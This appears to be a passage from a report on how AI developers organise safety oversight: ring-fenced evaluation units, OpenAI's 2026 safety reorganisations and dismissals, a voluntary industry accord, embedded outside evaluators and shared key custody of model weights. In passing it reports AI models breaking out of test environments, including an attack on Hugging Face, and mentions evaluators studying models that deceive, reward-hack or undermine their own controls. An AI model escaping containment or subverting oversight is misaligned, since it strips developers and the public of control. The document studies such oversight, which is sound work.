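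The developer can measure the unit's influence by recording when the unit first comments on each important decision and whether the research team makes the changes it requests. If the team accepts most requests made before training but few made afterwards, the unit is giving its advice too late. A few of its staff could attend planning meetings without discussing their secret results. They would have to be careful, because even a question about a particular dataset can reveal what the unit has found.

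### Mistakes that too few people can see

When fewer people read a test result, a mistake in it is more likely to go unnoticed. The formula for the chance of a leak also gives the chance that somebody notices a mistake. Suppose each reader has a 5% chance of spotting a particular error, independently of the others, and the same 0.1% yearly chance of leaking as before. Both percentages are invented.

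| Readers | Chance that someone spots the error | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 87% | 3.9% |

Adding 30 readers makes the error much less likely to survive, but it makes a leak nearly four times as likely. Whether this is worth it depends on what the document contains. A 3.9% chance of a leak could be far too high for a report that explains how to build a weapon. If the report records only that a model failed a test, the unit could allow many more readers.

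The independence assumption overstates the advantage of the larger group, since 40 people with the same training may all miss the same thing. A reader who has used a different method is probably more useful than several who would have done the test the same way.

The developer can estimate how common undetected errors are by repeating some of the unit's old tests. Each year, a qualified person from outside the testing team could redo a random tenth of them inside the unit's perimeter and report how many verdicts change. If five out of 50 change, about one in ten of the others may be wrong too, though such a small sample gives only a rough estimate. The unit should expect some mistakes, so if these checks never find any, the committee should ask how thorough they were.

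### Slowing down on evidence that staff cannot see

The discussion of costs so far has assumed that the rest of the company obeys the unit. A 2023 blog post, *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, doubts that a company can be careful if its staff are not convinced of the need for care. It examines a plan to use weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe, and to stop whenever the next system would be too dangerous. The post argues that this can work only if stopping is a real possibility each time and everyone with influence, including senior engineers, is ready to stop.

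Employees who do not believe in the danger will tend to evade the safety rules or follow them only on paper. A pause also leaves people with nothing to do, and those who fear for their jobs will press their managers to start again. The best researchers can leave and continue the same work at a less careful company. The post therefore treats caution as more a problem of culture than of procedure. It cites a group of hospitals that reported far fewer accidents after about eight years of effort, but notes that some people expect very powerful AI sooner than that.

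The post relies mainly on its author's experience of trying to change organisations, and the author is unsure whether to believe the hospitals' figures. Developers have since shown that they can pause. But when OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models in the summer of 2026, its staff could read about the break-in at Hugging Face in the news. A unit that found a dangerous ability in an unpublicised test would be asking people to stop because of something they had never seen.

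Engineers need good reasons to believe in a safety practice, and a ring-fenced unit would have to keep some of the most convincing ones secret. The post does not discuss secret evidence, but this secrecy makes the problem it describes worse. After two or three unexplained stops, a sceptical engineer may conclude that the unit is protecting its own importance. If the unit is also sometimes wrong, the engineer will have heard about its mistakes but not about the dangers it found.

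One reply is that staff can do without the full evidence if they get a good summary. The unit could say that a model gave five out of six novices meaningful help with a task that none of them could do alone, without naming the task. Such a summary will satisfy people who already trust the unit, but it will do less to convince those who suspect that the test was too easy or the novices too skilled, because it leaves out the details they would want to check.

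Cleared representatives could check those details. Each large research group should choose its own, since an engineer has little reason to believe someone the unit picked. The unit would vet the representatives, who would then read the full evidence and tell their colleagues whether it supported the decision. Adding 20 representatives to the unit's 60 people on the access list would raise the chance of a leak in a year from 5.8% to 7.7%, under the earlier assumptions.

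British bank regulation provides a small example of this arrangement. The panel that reviewed ring-fencing also had to judge whether banks were speculating with their own money. It read the banks' confidential returns to the regulator and reported that they were not doing so to any significant extent. Because it could not publish the returns, readers had to trust the panel, but its members came from outside both the banks and the regulator.

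Gross's study also offers some indirect support. Government research contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, and he found no detectable loss of later citations to their patents. The permission may have helped, but so may having the government as a customer, and Gross did not test which made the difference.

Representatives would not solve every problem the post describes. They may come to share the unit's views after a year of reading its files, so each group should be able to replace its representatives. They also cannot stop a colleague who accepts the evidence from leaving for a competitor, or give the rest of the team something to do. To address those problems, the developer needs a plan for what its researchers would work on during a pause and a promise that nobody will lose their job because of one. It can share both with all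 3,000 employees without revealing any of the evidence.

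## Separate unit or embedded team: what AI developers have done

In 2026 OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to its researchers. It wanted to involve them earlier, but its safety teams lost some independence.

### The July merger

On 10 July 2026, Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. OpenAI had just put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, and made her vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. According to Stan, OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

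Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff. He wrote that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Speed is a serious argument for putting safety and research under the same boss. If a safety review takes three weeks, it fills about 12% of a six-month release cycle, and the testers can wait until training ends. In a six-week cycle, the review takes up half the time, so the testers have to start while researchers are still changing the model, and they need to hear about each change within hours. If safety and research have separate bosses, two departments may have to agree on every change to the schedule, which a shared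 boss can settle in one conversation.

*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a critical newsletter article, pointed out that the safety teams report to Glaese, the head of research and safety, and that Glaese reports to Chen. Nobody in that line is independent of research. If a test suggests delaying a model, Glaese must decide how hard to press for the delay while also being responsible for the research that produced the model. Her background in alignment may help her judge such disputes well, but her successor may have a different background. A tester who disagrees with either of them would have to appeal to Chen, whose department builds the models.

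Chen's argument is strongest early in a model's development, and the critics' argument is strongest just before a launch, when a delay could cost a lot of money. OpenAI did keep some oversight outside the research department, in a committee of the board and in its Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI (2025) described its Preparedness team as identifying, forecasting and measuring frontier capabilities and possible catastrophic risks. OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and moved its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and cyber, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 17 August 2026). Nobody appeared to have lost their job. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had held the post only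 since February, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026).

OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing Constantin's article. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

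According to both accounts, OpenAI divided the work by subject, but they differ on whether the people doing it still form a team. This matters because some dangers span more than one subject. For example, a model that is good at hacking might use that skill to get around the controls on self-improvement experiments. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had a complete overview. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has one, which may be enough if she has the time and staff to combine the results.

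OpenAI continued its assessments after the reported change and reached its conclusion about Astra's hacking ability about a week later, on 6 August. In its Preparedness Framework, quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The promise is voluntary, although EU law has required frontier developers to adopt a policy of this kind since August 2025. The people who assess the models can therefore stop some of the company's most valuable work, so their manager has a strong interest in the result.

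OpenAI has dissolved several safety teams. It closed its Superalignment team in 2024 and, according to CTech, also closed a team on readiness for artificial general intelligence. In early 2026 it broke up its mission alignment team, created in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". He resigned in July.

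But OpenAI was reorganising much more than safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Sam Altman's deputy had all left within about a month, as the company prepared to go public. One source called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. In November OpenAI broke up its robotics team too. UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team* reported that the researchers joined Chen's group and the applied and hardware staff joined a larger division under Greg Brockman, the company's president.

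OpenAI seems to prefer a few large departments to many small ones, so the changes to its safety teams may not have been aimed at safety in particular. They could still do more damage to safety than to other work, because a safety team inside a research department has to be able to tell that department to stop. A robotics team in the same position can build robots as well as before.

### What the dates can prove

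The timing gives little reason to think that the reorganisations caused the summer's break-ins, although they happened close together. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the attack to July, the month of the merger, so the safety teams had worked under Glaese for a few weeks at most. OpenAI may well have set up the test environment before the merger. The reported end of the Preparedness team came after the attack and cannot have caused it.

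The failure in September, when a model in training got limited internet access, came after both changes. But companies with different safety structures were making the same kind of mistake. Anthropic's models had also broken out of badly isolated tests, and Meta disclosed a similar incident.

Axios cited a Wired report that OpenAI's teams overseeing alignment for its strongest models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when the escapes came to light. The reorganisation could have slowed OpenAI's response without causing the break-in. Better evidence of whether it contributed to the break-in would be a record of who approved the test environment, whether anyone in safety objected, and who overruled them.

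### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI defended its decision the previous week to dismiss three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what they had described in public. OpenAI said the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

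The researchers disputed this account in an open letter to the board, its Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They denied mishandling sensitive information or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied telling the news outlet The Information about new model designs that make a model's reasoning harder to follow.

Those jobs required a lot of contact with outsiders. Boise State Public Radio reported that Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to the letter, he believed he was following company policy when he talked to them to build trust, while OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation. Balesni was trying to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, removed sensitive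 details before sharing anything, and had the support of executives and board members.

Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email inbox. She said the company had granted her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not act when she asked them to remove it. By her account, she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

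Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI says it has evidence but will not publish it, and the researchers are not neutral about their own dismissal. But a confidentiality rule can discourage dissent even if the company applies it honestly, because the remaining staff see only that three outspoken colleagues were dismissed. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew which contacts with outside experts the company allowed.

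A ring-fenced unit would make this problem worse. Its staff would handle more secrets than other employees, so a manager who wanted to get rid of an awkward tester could more easily identify a breach, and fewer people could check whether it was real. But a unit that could never dismiss anyone for mishandling information would be useless for custody.

The charter could let the unit suspend a tester's access within minutes of a suspected breach while continuing to pay them. The unit could then dismiss the tester only if a member of the board committee who is allowed to read the evidence agreed. Staff who deal with outsiders should also get written permission stating whom they may talk to and about what. If the rules change during an emergency, as they apparently did at OpenAI, nobody should lose their job for following the old ones.

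### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Three other large developers have also given particular people or committees responsibility for severe risks. The arrangements described in their published 2025 policies fall short of a ring-fenced unit, though the companies revise these policies regularly.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. In the 2025 version, this officer approves decisions to train or deploy a model, reviews major contracts and tells the board about serious breaches of the policy. The officer makes the most important judgements jointly with the chief executive. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a cofounder who was also its chief science officer. This is the kind of dual-hatting that weakened the NNSA, since Kaplan would be judging models built by his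 own side of the company. But he also had more influence than an outsider would have had, which is useful to a safety officer.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the daily work and does not hold models or run tests. Its members own no shares in the company, and Anthropic designed it so that they would eventually choose a majority of the board. A chief executive who wanted to weaken the officer's role would then face a board majority that investors did not choose. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent.

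Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a warning threshold for a dangerous capability, a body such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews and approves the response plan. A council can bring together people who understand biology, security and the product, but its members belong to other departments and serve on it only part time.

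Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a leadership team can approve a release or require more tests and safeguards. The framework goes further than the others in restricting who can access a dangerous model. If a model reaches the framework's critical level, Meta promises to stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. These access limits would be temporary and apply to one model, and the executives who want to release it would set and supervise them.

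| Arrangement | Charter | Protected budget | Security perimeter | Reporting line past the managers it constrains | Parent owns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety teams after July 2026 | Partial | None published | Not their own | No, though a board committee oversees major decisions | Yes |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Partial | None published | Not its own | Partial, through reports to the board | Yes |
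| Google DeepMind's councils | Partial | None published | Not their own | No | Yes |
| Meta's leadership review | Partial | None published | Partial, for the most dangerous models | No | Yes |

"Partial" in the charter column means the company has published the body's task but can rewrite it. Each company has written down who decides, but the budget column is empty because none has promised those people a minimum of staff or computing power.

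OpenAI has one outside constraint that the table leaves out. When the company restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments that left its nonprofit parent in control of certain safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report on the restructuring, lists how quickly to resume training after the Hugging Face incident as one of these decisions. The report is partisan, and it found early warning signs that the nonprofit was not exercising the oversight it should. The commitments are unusual because OpenAI made them to officials who can go to court, so its board cannot easily drop them in private.

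### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

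1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, and prevent it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people running the controls, receives reports from them and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the faults get fixed.

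The fourth layer comes closest to a ring fence, because it lets the checkers report to the board without relying on the managers they check. The published terms do not require a protected budget or a separate security perimeter, and they do not give the internal team the power to stop anything.

The invented developer could meet all four commitments cheaply. It could keep its current controls, assign five people in the legal department to check them, hire an audit firm for a month each year, and ask three independent directors to read the reports. The research department would still hold every dangerous version of the model, and the chief financial officer could cut the five checkers to two.

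The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories left open whether the measures should "over time" become law, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Some states have gone further, with Illinois requiring safety audits and California creating a process in October for validating AI auditors. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles.

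The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually cover budgets and perimeters. But the law firm warned that these meetings might raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs had already sued, alleging that the companies had coordinated to "pace" AI development.

### An internal audit function

The accord's second layer is a form of internal audit, which large companies have long used to check their accounts. Auditors check a sample of past decisions to see whether people followed the rules, rather than approving each decision.

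Suppose the invented developer approved 300 uses of its unreleased models last year, and an auditor picks 30 at random to check whether staff ran the required tests first. If staff skipped the tests for 15 of the 300 uses, the auditor has about an 80% chance of finding at least one violation. If they skipped the tests for only three, the chance falls to 27%. A random sample will therefore usually reveal widespread carelessness, but it will probably miss a single exception that an executive arranged for an important launch. The auditors should examine every exception that a senior manager granted and use the random sample for everything else.

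Internal audit mainly serves independent judgement, because it shows the board whether decision-makers had the evidence they were supposed to have. It also helps custody a little, since an auditor who compares the list of people with access to the weights with the list of current staff may find accounts that should have been closed. Internal audit is cheap, and most auditors never need access to a model. But they review decisions only after they are made, and by then a stolen or released model cannot be recovered.

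### Embedded outside evaluators

On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic had already promised to do. Boise State Public Radio quoted him as offering them "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower than that pledge.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to undermine their own alignment and controls, or those of their successors. They will also examine whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens while OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether someone reading the models' reasoning could detect it.

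Transluce's team will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the model's trainers did not intend). ITPro reported that METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

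OpenAI keeps some control over what Apollo can see and publish. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

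Apollo also won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is probably the most useful term in the agreement. If OpenAI refuses to share the records of a training run, Apollo can tell readers that its conclusion does not cover that run. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cool-off periods, which could discourage assessors from being lenient with a company they hope to join.

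Korbak, by then dismissed, wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had an employee's access and were not "hired to do a specific job". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, which asks for less than the pledge. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that the programme met the Accord's standard, and hoped that OpenAI was using the pilot as a step towards meeting the pledge.

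Outside evaluators make judgement more independent, although an organisation that wants a second contract may be reluctant to embarrass the developer that hired it. They also weaken custody slightly. Under the earlier assumptions, adding six people to the hypothetical unit's list of 60 would raise the chance of at least one leak in a year from 5.8% to 6.4%.

Evaluators also leave, so a team that stays for four months cannot judge a model the company trains in the fifth. No assessor can stop a launch under the published terms. A ring-fenced unit would be there throughout, and evaluators could spend their short visits checking its verdicts. That would be a better use of six people than trying to follow everything a large company does.

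### Custody by an outside body

A developer could also ask an outside body to help guard its most dangerous models. Handing over the only copy of a model would stop the developer from studying it, so sharing a key is more practical. The invented developer could encrypt the stored copy of its unsafeguarded model and give half the key to the outside body. Each time the unit wanted to run a test, the body would supply its half to an approved machine. Neither side could open the file alone, and a thief who broke into the outside body would get only its half of the key, not the model.

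Giving an outside body a second key helps protect the model, even from the developer's own executives, who could not order that body to help them. It would improve decisions about which tests to run only if the body asked what each test was for and had staff who could assess the answer. The key stops protecting the model once a machine has loaded it, because the weights are then in memory in usable form. The models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 were already running, so a second keyholder would have prevented those incidents only by refusing to let the tests start.

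Shared custody suits a model that few people use, such as one the company has decided not to release. It would be much harder for a commercial model, which has to start on new machines at any hour as demand rises. If the outside body responded slowly, customers would lose service, and the developer would soon ask for emergency access to the whole key.

No frontier developer has announced an arrangement with an outside keyholder. The NNSA tested Claude in a top secret environment, but Anthropic kept its own copies of the model. Crowell & Moring note that in June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government can examine frontier models before release. That system covers only the assessment of models and leaves the weights with the developer. A government agency would have the guards and secure buildings to act as keyholder, but it might want to use the model's hacking ability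 itself. A private body would need steady funding from someone other than the developer, because a developer that funded it could take back control by declining to renew the contract.
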